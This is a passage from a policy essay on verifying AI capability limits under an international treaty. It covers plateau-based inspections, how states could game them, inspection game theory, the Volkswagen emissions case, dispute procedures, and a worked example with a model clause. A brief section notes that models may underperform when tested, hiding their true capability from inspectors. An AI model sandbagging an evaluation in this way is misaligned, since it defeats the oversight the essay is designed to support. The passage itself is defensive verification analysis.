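The parties must also decide which of a model's answers to score. In runs without feedback, when McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer instead of the best one, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks. Scoring the best answer is safer for a treaty, because an attacker can often tell when an attack has worked.

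Partial credit would let inspectors learn more from each run. In the tests of optstop, continuous scores reached the target precision after only 54 to 142 of 2,000 planned runs, far fewer than pass-or-fail scores needed. If inspectors scored attacks by the share of steps completed, they might therefore need fewer runs to measure the slope. The parties would have to agree on another way to calculate the upper bound, because the rule of three works only for pass-or-fail results. They would also have to agree on how much each step counts toward the score.

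## How parties could game or contest the criterion

The governments that negotiate the rule and supply the model would have a large stake in the inspection. The effort budget, the search axes and the flatness threshold all affect whether a model passes, so each party has a reason to bargain over them beforehand and look for gaps in them afterwards. Parties could also contest which runs count as successes, since even reviewers with no stake in an inspection can disagree about that.

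### What each party would want

An inspected state whose model is close to the capability limit wants measured performance to level off early. During negotiations, it can argue for few search axes and a simple scaffold, citing the need to protect its secrets. During the inspection, it can withhold its best techniques or supply slow chips and faulty tools.

A weak scaffold alone could hide much of a model's capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Inspectors whose treaty allowed only the first scaffold might have reported a plateau near 5 percent.

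A rival state wants measured performance to keep rising, even if the model is harmless, because each extra week of testing delays the other state's product or weapon. It also gives more time near the model to inspectors who may report to the rival's intelligence service. The rival can prolong testing by proposing new methods one at a time or by disputing how late successes are classified.

The inspectorate wants to close cases within its budget. If it has money for ten full inspections and states declare twelve models, even honest staff who are short of time will be tempted to call a doubtful performance curve flat.

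A state that trails today but expects to lead in five years may also prefer a small budget and a generous threshold, even though those terms would make it easier for today's leader to pass. Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that states have used arms control to seek advantage as well as stability. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites his finding that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

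Parties to any deal contest its terms to some extent. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that negotiators must balance the shared benefits of cooperation against each side's wish for the best terms. Uncertainty about which state will lead in AI may help, because a state that could end up either inspecting or being inspected has reason to want a fair rule.

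### A simple inspection game

Since the 1960s, game theorists have studied inspectors who cannot check everything and states that may want to cheat. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) sets out an arms control version of this problem that also fits a plateau rule. Under such a rule, a state complies by revealing its model's full capability and accepting the treaty's restrictions, and cheats by hiding a capability above the limit.

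| The state | The inspection | Payoff to the state | Payoff to the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Clears the model | 0 | 0 |
| Complies | Raises a false alarm | −f | −e |
| Cheats | Finds the capability | −b | −a |
| Cheats | Misses the capability | d | −c |

All the letters stand for positive numbers. A missed violation is worse for the inspectorate than a detected one (c is larger than a), and a false alarm costs the state less than being caught (f is smaller than b). Let β be the chance that the inspection misses a hidden capability, and α the chance that it raises a false alarm about a state that complies. Cheating then brings the state dβ − b(1 − β) on average, and complying brings −fα. The state does better by complying if:

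β < (b − fα) / (b + d)

Suppose a state gains 3 if it cheats successfully and loses 1 if it is caught. If there are no false alarms, β must be below 25 percent to deter cheating, so inspectors need a better than 75 percent chance of finding the capability. If the gain rises to 9, they need a better than 90 percent chance.

False alarms make deterrence harder because they harm states that comply. A model with half the permitted slope would fail the strict slope test with 1,000 runs about 78 percent of the time. If the delay and suspicion from each such failure amount to a loss of 0.5 for the state, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 75 to about 85 percent. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the chance of a false alarm grows. A rival that provokes false alarms to cause delay therefore also makes cheating more attractive.

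Avenhaus finds that inspectors gain from announcing their rule in advance. Suppose they decide privately whether to test at all, and they want to avoid false alarms. If they were sure that the state would comply, they would not test, and the state could then cheat safely. So the state cheats some of the time. If the inspectors instead credibly commit to testing every time, at an announced level of strictness that is high enough, the state has no reason to cheat.

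A plateau rule in a treaty would be a commitment of this kind. The parties could publish the budget and the threshold but keep the test tasks secret, because the state only needs to know that it would probably be caught.

An inspectorate with too little money cannot make that commitment for every model. Von Stengel (2014) extends an older game in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. As a simple illustration, suppose the inspectorate can test two of five models, chosen at random, and has an 80 percent chance of finding a hidden capability in a model it tests. The chance of detecting a hidden capability in any given model is then 32 percent. If successful cheating is still worth 3, the penalty would have to exceed about 6.4 to deter it.

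These figures are invented. In practice neither side would know β, though they could estimate it through joint exercises. The state's own belief about β matters most, because a state that underestimates the inspectors may cheat even if they would probably catch it.

### Access that verifies too little or reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman explain why a state might refuse inspections even if it does not intend to cheat. In their model, an arms control deal has to meet two requirements. Inspectors need enough access that they would probably detect cheating, but they must not learn so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information in a war or an arms race than keep the deal. No deal is possible if the access needed to detect cheating would reveal too much. If inspections revealed only whether a state complied, a deal would always be possible in the model, however great the temptation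 to cheat.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have exposed its weakness. The head of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise of protection. Coe and Vaynman also attribute much of Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. A state might similarly resist an AI inspection because its model is worse than its rivals believe. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation whenever a state refuses access, but parties that did so would sometimes accuse a state that is well below the limit.

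The following example combines the two requirements with the inspection game. Suppose prompts sent over a remote connection would expose a hidden capability 30 percent of the time. Adding tools and scaffolds raises this to 60 percent, and adding fine-tuning raises it to 80 percent. If deterrence requires a 75 percent chance of exposure, the inspectors need fine-tuning. A state that allows tools and scaffolds but not fine-tuning cannot reach an agreement on those terms.

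The parties could raise the penalty for cheating. With a gain of 3 from cheating, a 60 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it if the penalty exceeds 2. They could also add a separate source of evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a cheat has to defeat every independent check, so the chance of evading them all is the product of the chances of evading each one. If whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would reveal the capability half the time, the chance that both they and the inspectors miss it is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. The chance of detection is then 80 percent without fine-tuning, provided that the state cannot defeat both checks in the same way.

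The parties could also make the inspection reveal less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere inspections" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Similarly, protected hardware could run the inspectors' tests on an AI model and release only the scores, but inspectors would not learn from the scores alone why a run had failed or what to try next.

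Models are especially hard to inspect because the same system may write commercial software and attack networks. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. Inspectors who look for the military skill would also see the commercial product.

A state can use the tests to spy on another. Harack and colleagues give the example of a verifier who checks whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the other side's military. An international inspectorate that reported only whether a state complied would avoid this problem in principle. But Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may still doubt the inspectorate's impartiality or fear that spies will join its teams, as American agents reportedly joined UN inspection teams in Iraq.

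### What carmakers did with a known test

European regulators have long experience with a negotiated test that the companies being tested knew in advance. Until 2017, manufacturers measured a new car's fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. The rules left some conditions open, such as the laboratory's temperature, and manufacturers could legally choose those that favoured them.

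*From Laboratory to Road* (2019), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared vehicles' official emissions with their emissions in everyday driving, using data on about 1.3 million vehicles from eight countries. Real emissions were about 8 percent higher than official ones in 2001 and 39 percent higher in 2017. Over the same years, official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising*. Together, these figures imply that real emissions fell from about 184 to 165 grams per kilometre, a drop of about 10 percent, compared with 30 percent for official emissions.

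The timing fits the manufacturers' incentives. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) notes that the EU replaced voluntary commitments with mandatory targets in 2009, and the 2016 edition found that the gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015. This does not prove that the targets caused the increase, and part of the gap has causes unrelated to gaming. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* confirms that driving behaviour and traffic conditions strongly affect results on the road. But those causes would need to have changed a great deal in six years to explain the whole increase.

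Volkswagen went further and broke the law. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official tests and fully activated the emission controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide carried the software. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have kept producing good results. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

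From September 2017, the EU required an on-road pollutant test for new types of car. Its member states had negotiated the details, and at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, more than the European Commission had proposed. So even after the scandal, governments bargained for a margin that helped their own manufacturers. The EU also introduced a new laboratory test for carbon dioxide in 2017, but outside checks were still needed. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) examines the gap between official and real emissions under the new test.

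AI companies respond to numerical limits too. Harack and colleagues note that when the United States restricted chip exports to China, Nvidia designed new chips for the Chinese market. If a treaty sets its limit at 20 of 40 simulated networks, developers will have a reason to aim for 19.

An AI inspectorate could apply ICCT's method to publicly released models by comparing each model's plateau with the best score anyone had obtained on equivalent tasks a year later. Harack and colleagues note that users often keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release. If the plateaus were regularly 10 points too low, the inspectorate could widen the required gap below the capability limit. This check would never cover military models, and a released model might cause harm before the correction was made.

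### Training for a public evaluation

Developers can prepare a model for a known test much as carmakers prepared their cars. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* examines METR's estimates of the length of task that models can complete. In 2025, leading models advanced through the one-to-four-hour range, for which METR had only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or training machine-learning models, so a developer could train on similar material. One or two more successes would raise the estimate noticeably.

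The post does not accuse any company of doing this deliberately, since companies have commercial reasons to teach models these skills. A METR researcher replied that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people overrate the measure.

A state that wants to pass a treaty inspection, by contrast, needs a low score. *How to game the METR plot* speculates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks between two and four hours long partly because most were cybersecurity exercises, and developers were then cautious about that field. If so, training choices can lower a score on a known test as well as raise it. The treaty would still achieve its purpose if the model really lacked the dangerous skill, but a state that knew the exact tasks could produce a model that was weak on those and strong on similar ones.

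### Remedies and their costs

No treaty has tried these remedies in an AI inspection, and several are suggestions without any direct precedent.

| Tactic | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a model for known tasks | Undisclosed tasks | The inspected state cannot easily check that the tasks are not a means of spying |
| Preparing for a known search plan | Axes or settings drawn at random | A draw can leave out a useful combination |
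| Negotiating a narrow list of axes | Effort reserved for the inspectors' own ideas | The inspected state has less certainty about what will happen |
| Supplying slow chips or faulty tools | The same tests on a model of known ability | Fewer runs remain for the model under inspection |
| Withholding the best techniques | Declarations with penalties | The developer has to put its engineering secrets on record |
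| Closing a case too early | Rewards for finding missed capability | More people learn how to make the model dangerous |
| Asking for endless further tests | A fixed share of runs for the rival's proposals | A good proposal may come too late |

Undisclosed tasks stop being useful once the inspected state has seen them. If it may have seen all 40 networks by the end of an inspection, a pool of 400 lasts for ten inspections. To reassure the inspected state that the tasks are not a means of spying, reviewers from neutral countries could examine them first, as Harack and colleagues suggest. Inspectors could also replace some undisclosed tasks with public ones built for the same declared purpose. A sharp change in the results would suggest that the undisclosed tasks measured something else.

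The random draw has to take place after the state has handed over its model, and neither side should be able to control it. Each could submit a sealed random number, and the inspectorate could combine the two. But even with a fair draw, inspectors who tested only four of eight axes would miss any given axis half the time. They would test both of two particular axes in only 21 percent of draws, so they would usually miss a gain that needed both. It would be safer to test every axis a little and use the draw to decide which ones to search more deeply. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should put the most effort where a violation would be most profitable, so the draw could favour axes such as tools and fine-tuning.

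Random inspection also fails if the other side can spot the inspectors. Avenhaus found that Munich's public transport checked tickets about as often as his theory recommended, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. He thinks this was partly because habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise them. A state that supplies the chips for an AI inspection can likewise see which tests use the most computation.

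Reserving some runs for evaluators to use as they choose, such as the fifth suggested earlier, helps if the list of axes was too narrow from the start. But it doesn't give evaluators any extra access, so if a state kept fine-tuning out of the treaty, they couldn't use it in the reserved runs either.

Inspectors could check the test site by running a model of known ability. Suppose outside teams have gotten an openly available model to succeed on 30 of 40 networks, but inspectors using the same model at the state's facility succeed on only 18. Something in the inspectors' equipment or methods is lowering the score, so a plateau by the state's own model is weak evidence that its evaluation is complete. One run per network would be enough to detect a drop this large. The state could still give the open model good chips and its own model bad ones, so inspectors should run both on the same equipment,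 in mixed order.

Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use the developer's training algorithm to build small models on known data, and estimate from these how capable the full model should be. If the full model performed far below the estimate, the gap would need an explanation. This would be difficult to arrange because the algorithm may be the developer's most sensitive secret.

The developer would declare the highest score it had obtained and the methods that produced it, replacing the unverified assurances that METR accepted from OpenAI. A false declaration would be a breach even if the model stayed below the capability limit. To protect secrets, the developer could give the inspectorate a hash of the declaration and reveal the declaration itself only in a dispute. Harack and colleagues warn that sealed information may contain a lie that nobody will discover until it is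 opened.

The penalty for a false declaration would have to be large to deter one. Suppose inspectors could prove only one in five false declarations, and a state gained 3 units by hiding a capability undetected. Getting caught would then have to leave the state more than 12 units worse off than declaring honestly. A treaty could hardly impose that on a great power. Requiring the state's own regulator to certify the declaration might be more effective, since a lie would then discredit the regulator as well as the developer.

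Rewards for finding further gains would counter the inspectorate's wish to close cases. A second team could earn a bonus for each network it added to the first team's plateau, but only after confirming the gain on new networks, so that lucky runs earned nothing. The teams should not be able to share the money, or the first could leave easy gains for the second. Software companies pay similar bounties for reports of security flaws, and Harack and colleagues suggest bounties for the verification infrastructure itself.

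Giving the rival a fixed share of the runs would let it propose methods without letting it delay the inspection. If it had 480 of 4,800 runs, proposing more methods would leave fewer runs for each one but would not extend the inspection.

### Tactics without a good answer

No test can expose a technique for raising the model's performance that only the inspected state's engineers know. A penalty for false declarations may deter them from hiding it, and a whistleblower may reveal it, but the capability curve looks the same whether or not they are withholding a technique. A rival state can also keep a technique secret until the model has passed, then reveal it to contest the result, and nobody could prove that the rival had known about it earlier.

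Models may also underperform when tested, so a plateau is weak evidence of low capability unless the parties have separate reasons to believe the model performed at its best. Fine-tuning can provide some evidence of this, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that it depends on examples of the task, which humans cannot supply for skills that no human has. Comparison with an open model does not help, because the open model may perform at its best on the same test even if the evaluated model does not.

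Inspectors also cannot fix weak terms that the parties agreed to. If the treaty allows a scaffold that everyone knows is poor, the inspectors will reach a plateau, follow every rule and still report a misleading result. The reserved runs reduce this problem only if the parties agreed to them, and a state that wanted a poor scaffold would probably also resist a large reserve.

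## Closing an inspection, settling objections and reopening the case

A plateau ends a dispute only if the parties have agreed beforehand what legal effect it will have. A government could still reject the result after inspectors have finished every run and calculated a slope below the flatness threshold. The parties therefore need to agree on who can change the rule, who declares an inspection complete, how others may object, and what the inspected state may do with its model in the meantime.

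### Treaty text, annex or manual

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose letting the inspectorate choose and update its own test methods. Article XIII of their draft gives this power to a Coalition Technical Body, which may test models that parties have trained within the agreement's limits on computation. Those limits are the main restriction the agreement places on developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at MIRI, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks.

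They give a good reason for this freedom. Someone could discover a new way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better on a critical test. If every new method needed a treaty amendment, inspectors would have to keep using the old prompts for years.

But the tests in the MIRI draft only help the technical body judge whether to revise the limits on training, chips and research, so a poor method would mainly lead to a poorly chosen limit. Under a treaty that limits capabilities, the same test would determine whether a state may use a particular model, so governments will want more control over the test.

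Even the MIRI draft delegates less than Article XIII suggests. Each member of its Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, and the first members are the United States and China. Either could block a method that made its own models look dangerous. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a different version. Its *Article III* gives the council 15 members, who decide by majority if they cannot agree within 24 hours. If only the required minimum of ten attend, six votes are enough. The United States and China could both lose such a vote, so neither is likely to accept this version.

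The case for fixed text is that a government that ratifies a number knows what it has agreed to, and a developer can plan for it. Fixed text also prevents a rival from persuading the inspectorate to double the effort budget when a model is about to pass. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should agree on capability thresholds while designing a test, because disputes do much more harm at the final assessment.

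Negotiators have tended to protect inspection rules from easy change. The nuclear test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention both exclude core rules on inspecting suspected violations from their simplified procedures for technical changes. Even a simplified change can take about a year. Under the test ban text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce that treaty, the council has 90 days to make a recommendation, states then have 90 days to object, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days later. If the token budget ought to double every six months, it would be about four times too small after a year.

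The parties could avoid choosing between these extremes by dividing the rule:

| Place | Who can change it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | All parties, by formal amendment | The capability limit, the form of the numerical test, the right to object, and what happens by default |
| Annex | A council, by a vote without vetoes | The effort budget, search axes, flatness threshold and safety margin |
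| Manual | The inspectorate, after notifying the parties | Test tasks, scaffolds and procedures for repairing faults |

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its numbers as best guesses that might belong outside the treaty, like the details of nuclear inspections, which each country negotiates separately with the IAEA. Separate agreements would work poorly for a plateau rule, because if one state negotiated a budget of 50 million tokens per run and another negotiated 200 million, nobody could fairly compare their results.

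The leading powers will find it difficult to accept a vote without vetoes. They might accept it more readily if the treaty capped how much the council could raise the budget in a year, and if each inspection followed the annex in force when it opened until it closed.

### Registering the plan before testing

Even a detailed annex leaves inspectors many choices, and a state that dislikes the result may claim they made them after seeing the scores. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a remedy that draws on practice in psychology and software testing. Evaluators set their goals, choose their methods and specify their analysis, then submit the plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data. They may adjust the plan after pilot tests, but must record each change and explain it in the final report. This makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

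Carro and colleagues expect the protocol to be most useful to small and medium-sized teams, and nobody has tried it between rival states. A public plan would also tell the inspected state what to prepare for. The inspectorate could instead seal the plan and give every party its hash. In a dispute, reviewers could open the plan and use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it.

The plan should state the number of runs, the settings on each axis, the scoring rules, how many times the inspectors may check whether the curve is flat, and how they will choose the final set-up. Inspectors will inevitably have to depart from the plan in some cases. If a simulated network crashes, for example, they have to repair it, but they should record the fault before rerunning the test, then report the result with and without that network.

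The MIRI draft would make such a plan hard to keep secret. Its Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates. Read literally, this includes the test tasks, so the two states with the most advanced models would see the tests in advance.

### Who closes the inspection and who may object

The inspectorate holds the records, so it is the natural body to declare an inspection complete. The test ban treaty includes a useful step before the report becomes final. The inspected state sees a draft and has 48 hours to comment and to point out secrets unrelated to the inspection. The inspectorate attaches these comments to the report.

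Other governments then need time to study the evaluation. Under the MIRI draft, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer it within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because digital developments spread quickly. Five days may be enough to answer a complaint, but METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation. An objection period of 14 days would give a rival government a chance to test its complaint on an openly available model.

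If the parties disagree, the outcome can depend on the default. Suppose that in a council of 15, six members are satisfied with an inspection, six are not, and three abstain. Neither side has the eight votes needed for a majority, so the inspection closes if the rules require a majority to keep it open and continues if they require a majority to close it. Closing by default may let a weak inspection stand, while continuing by default lets rivals hold up a harmless model by abstaining.

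With only two council members who must agree, the default outcome applies whenever they disagree. If an inspection of a Chinese model closes unless the council objects, China can block the objection, but if it continues until the council closes it, the United States can keep it open indefinitely. Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft have this weakness because they need the council's consensus, so either power could veto an inspection of its own sites.

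The numerical test could solve this problem by setting the default outcome. An inspection that passes would close unless an objection succeeds, and one that fails would remain unfinished. A small panel could then rule on objections in place of the council. The MIRI draft requires both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection to approve the inspectors, and the parties could choose the panel in the same way.

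Because a rival may object simply to cause delay, the treaty should require an objector to identify an error that could have changed the result, show that the inspected state withheld a method, or demonstrate a better method on an open model. A claim that the inspectors could have tried harder should not be enough. The test ban treaty lets its council suspend a state's right to request inspections if the state has abused that right, and an AI treaty could treat repeated baseless objections similarly.

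Objectors also need detailed results to examine. Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, most parties might receive only a summary, which they couldn't use to find a scoring error. The inspectorate could give all parties the scores and token counts for each run, and show the tasks and full records only to the panel.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Harack and colleagues point out that a state may need to supply a lot of evidence of different kinds, because tests that fail to find a capability cannot prove that the model lacks it. No model would pass if the inspected state had to prove that its model could never exceed the limit. But if the rival had to prove that the model was dangerous, the inspected state would benefit from making the inspection as weak as possible.

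Lawyers often handle such problems with a presumption, a conclusion that everyone accepts once someone has proved a simpler fact. Under the MIRI draft, if a developer breaks the limits on training without authorisation, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove the breach but not the intention.

A plateau could create a presumption that the model is below the limit, and anyone who disagreed would have to produce evidence. The presumption would apply only after the inspected state had given the promised access and declared its own best score, and the model had passed the numerical test. Until then, the parties would treat the model as uncleared.

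A plateau is weaker evidence than a proof, so this presumption has to be easier to overturn. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors usually start from a state's declarations while others look for omissions. If a whistleblower shows that the state's engineers hid a better scaffold from the inspectors, the model should lose its clearance at once, even if the inspectors made no mistakes and the performance curve was perfectly flat.

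### When performance is still rising at the end

Some inspections will use up the budget before the model's measured performance stops rising. The obvious response is to allow more time. Under the test ban treaty, inspectors who ask for an extension must specify which techniques they will use during it. The same requirement would stop AI inspectors from asking for more runs without a plan.

More effort may not produce a plateau, however. If scores keep rising with each doubling of the budget, as they did on AISI's cyber tasks, inspectors could make runs eight times as long and find scores still rising at least as fast with each doubling. One extension would show whether the curve was close to levelling off. After that, the parties need an outcome that does not depend on a plateau.

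They could restrict the model provisionally. The MIRI draft lets the technical body pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities until the body considers it safe to continue, with no deadline. An inspected state would fear that such a pause might never end. The draft also lets the technical body's head tighten some limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. That 30-day limit would not work for restrictions on the United States or China, because either could veto the renewal of a restriction on itself. It would be safer to keep the restriction until a new inspection and set a deadline for the inspectorate to begin one.

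The inspectors' report also needs a third possible result, "not determined", besides "below the limit" and "above the limit". This result would leave the case open, as the IAEA can do. States would have to choose its consequences carefully. If it carried no penalty, a state with a dangerous model would prefer it to a completed test and might slow the inspection to get it. If it led to sanctions, a rival would have more reason to prolong the testing.

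A moderate consequence would be to let the state use the model in monitored data centres but not release or transfer it. The parties could set the date of the next inspection according to the score. If the limit were 20 of 40 networks, inspectors could reasonably wait longer to re-inspect a model that broke into 5 than one that broke into 18.

### How long a finding lasts and what reopens it

A finding should expire even if nobody has complained, because elicitation methods keep improving. A twelve-month limit would match the IAEA's yearly conclusions, though a shorter one may suit fields where testers progress quickly.

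A new elicitation technique is the strongest reason to reopen a case early. A state that proposes a technique should demonstrate it on an open model, which requires no access to the inspected model. If the technique improves the open model's performance by more than the inspected model's remaining distance to the capability limit, inspectors should try it on the inspected model. They do not need to repeat the rest of the inspection.

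Further training also makes the old result unreliable. The MIRI draft prohibits training an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations, but it lets parties carry out training runs below 10^22 operations without reporting them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a state could train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens without reporting it. That is more than enough to teach the model a specialised skill, so a treaty that limits capabilities would have to require notice of much smaller changes. Since developers update models often, inspectors could respond to a minor update by repeating only the most successful set-ups on new tasks.

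Cheaper computing can change the result even if the model and methods stay the same, because it raises the estimated residual gain. Each tenfold fall in price adds the slope's upper bound to the model's final total. The inspectorate can recalculate the total from its records whenever prices change, and it needs to retest the model only if the total crosses the limit.

These triggers should reopen the case automatically, because the inspected state could veto reopening if it required a council's consensus. A yearly maximum would limit the burden, as in the MIRI draft, which allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory.

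Reopening a case accomplishes little if the state has already published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A model intended for open release should therefore need a wider safety margin than one that stays in data centres under its developer's control.

### A model clause

This clause is an illustration. No treaty or published draft contains it.

1. Before testing begins, the inspectorate seals a test plan and gives every party its hash. The annex in force that day governs the inspection.
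2. The inspection is complete when the inspectors have spent the effort budget on all search axes and the upper bound on the slope is below the flatness threshold. The inspectorate clears the model if its final total is below the capability limit.
3. If the curve is not flat when the budget runs out, the inspectors extend the test once, with twice as many tokens per run. If it is still not flat, they report "not determined".
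4. Each party may object once, within 14 days of the report. It must show an error that could change the result, a method that the state withheld, or a new method that improves an open model by more than the distance between the final total and the limit.
5. The report stands unless two of three reviewers uphold the objection within 10 days. If they do, the inspectors test only the disputed point, and their second report is final.
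6. The state keeps the model in monitored data centres until a clearance takes effect.
7. A clearance lasts 12 months. It lapses earlier if the state trains the model further, if anyone demonstrates a new method that meets the standard in paragraph 4, or if cheaper computing raises the final total above the limit.

### A disputed case, day by day

Suppose the capability limit is 50 percent, the flatness threshold is 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the safety margin is 9 points. The attacker can spend $1,000 on each attempt, which buys 5 billion tokens. Because the clause allows two checks for flatness, the annex sets the confidence level for each at 97.5 percent instead of 95.

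On day 1, the inspectorate registers its plan. Over the next 19 days, inspectors try the agreed methods on practice networks and choose the best set-up. From day 21 to day 30, they measure it with five runs on each of 80 new networks, 400 runs in total, each using up to 50 million tokens. Two runs succeed in the second half of the token budget. The upper bound on the slope is about 6.0, so the curve is not flat, and the extension begins.

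By day 45 the inspectors have completed another 400 runs on fresh networks, this time with 100 million tokens each. Only one run succeeds late, and the upper bound falls to 4.6. The model's score is 28 percent. The attacker can use 50 times as many tokens as the inspectors, which gives a residual gain of 7.8 points. With the safety margin, the total is 44.8 percent, 5.2 points below the limit.

The inspected state receives the draft report on day 46 and comments on it. On day 48 the inspectorate sends all parties a report that clears the model. On day 58 a rival objects that the inspectors repaired three faulty networks during the second set of runs, and it presents a new scaffold that adds 8 points to an open model's score. The inspected state replies that the rival must have kept the scaffold secret for months. That may be true, but attackers could use the scaffold too, so the clause makes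 no exception for late disclosure.

The reviewers rule on day 68. They reject the complaint about repairs because the inspectors had recorded each fault before rerunning the test and the curve remains flat without those three networks. They uphold the part of the objection about the new scaffold after reproducing most of the gain from it.

The inspectors then test the inspected model with the scaffold in 400 more runs on new networks. The model had already passed, so these runs give it no extra chance to pass by luck. By day 83 its score has risen to 33 percent, with no late successes. The upper bound on the slope is 3.1, the residual gain is 5.2 points, and the final total is 47.2 percent. On day 84 the inspectorate issues its second report, and the clearance takes effect. A score of 36 percent would have put the total just above the limit. Without the objection, the state could have released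 the model on day 62.

By day 300, the price of computing has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. The attacker's $1,000 now buys 50 billion tokens, which raises the residual gain to 8.3 points and the total to 50.3 percent. The clearance lapses, although nobody has changed the model. The state moves the model back into monitored data centres, and the inspectorate registers a plan for a new test with longer runs.
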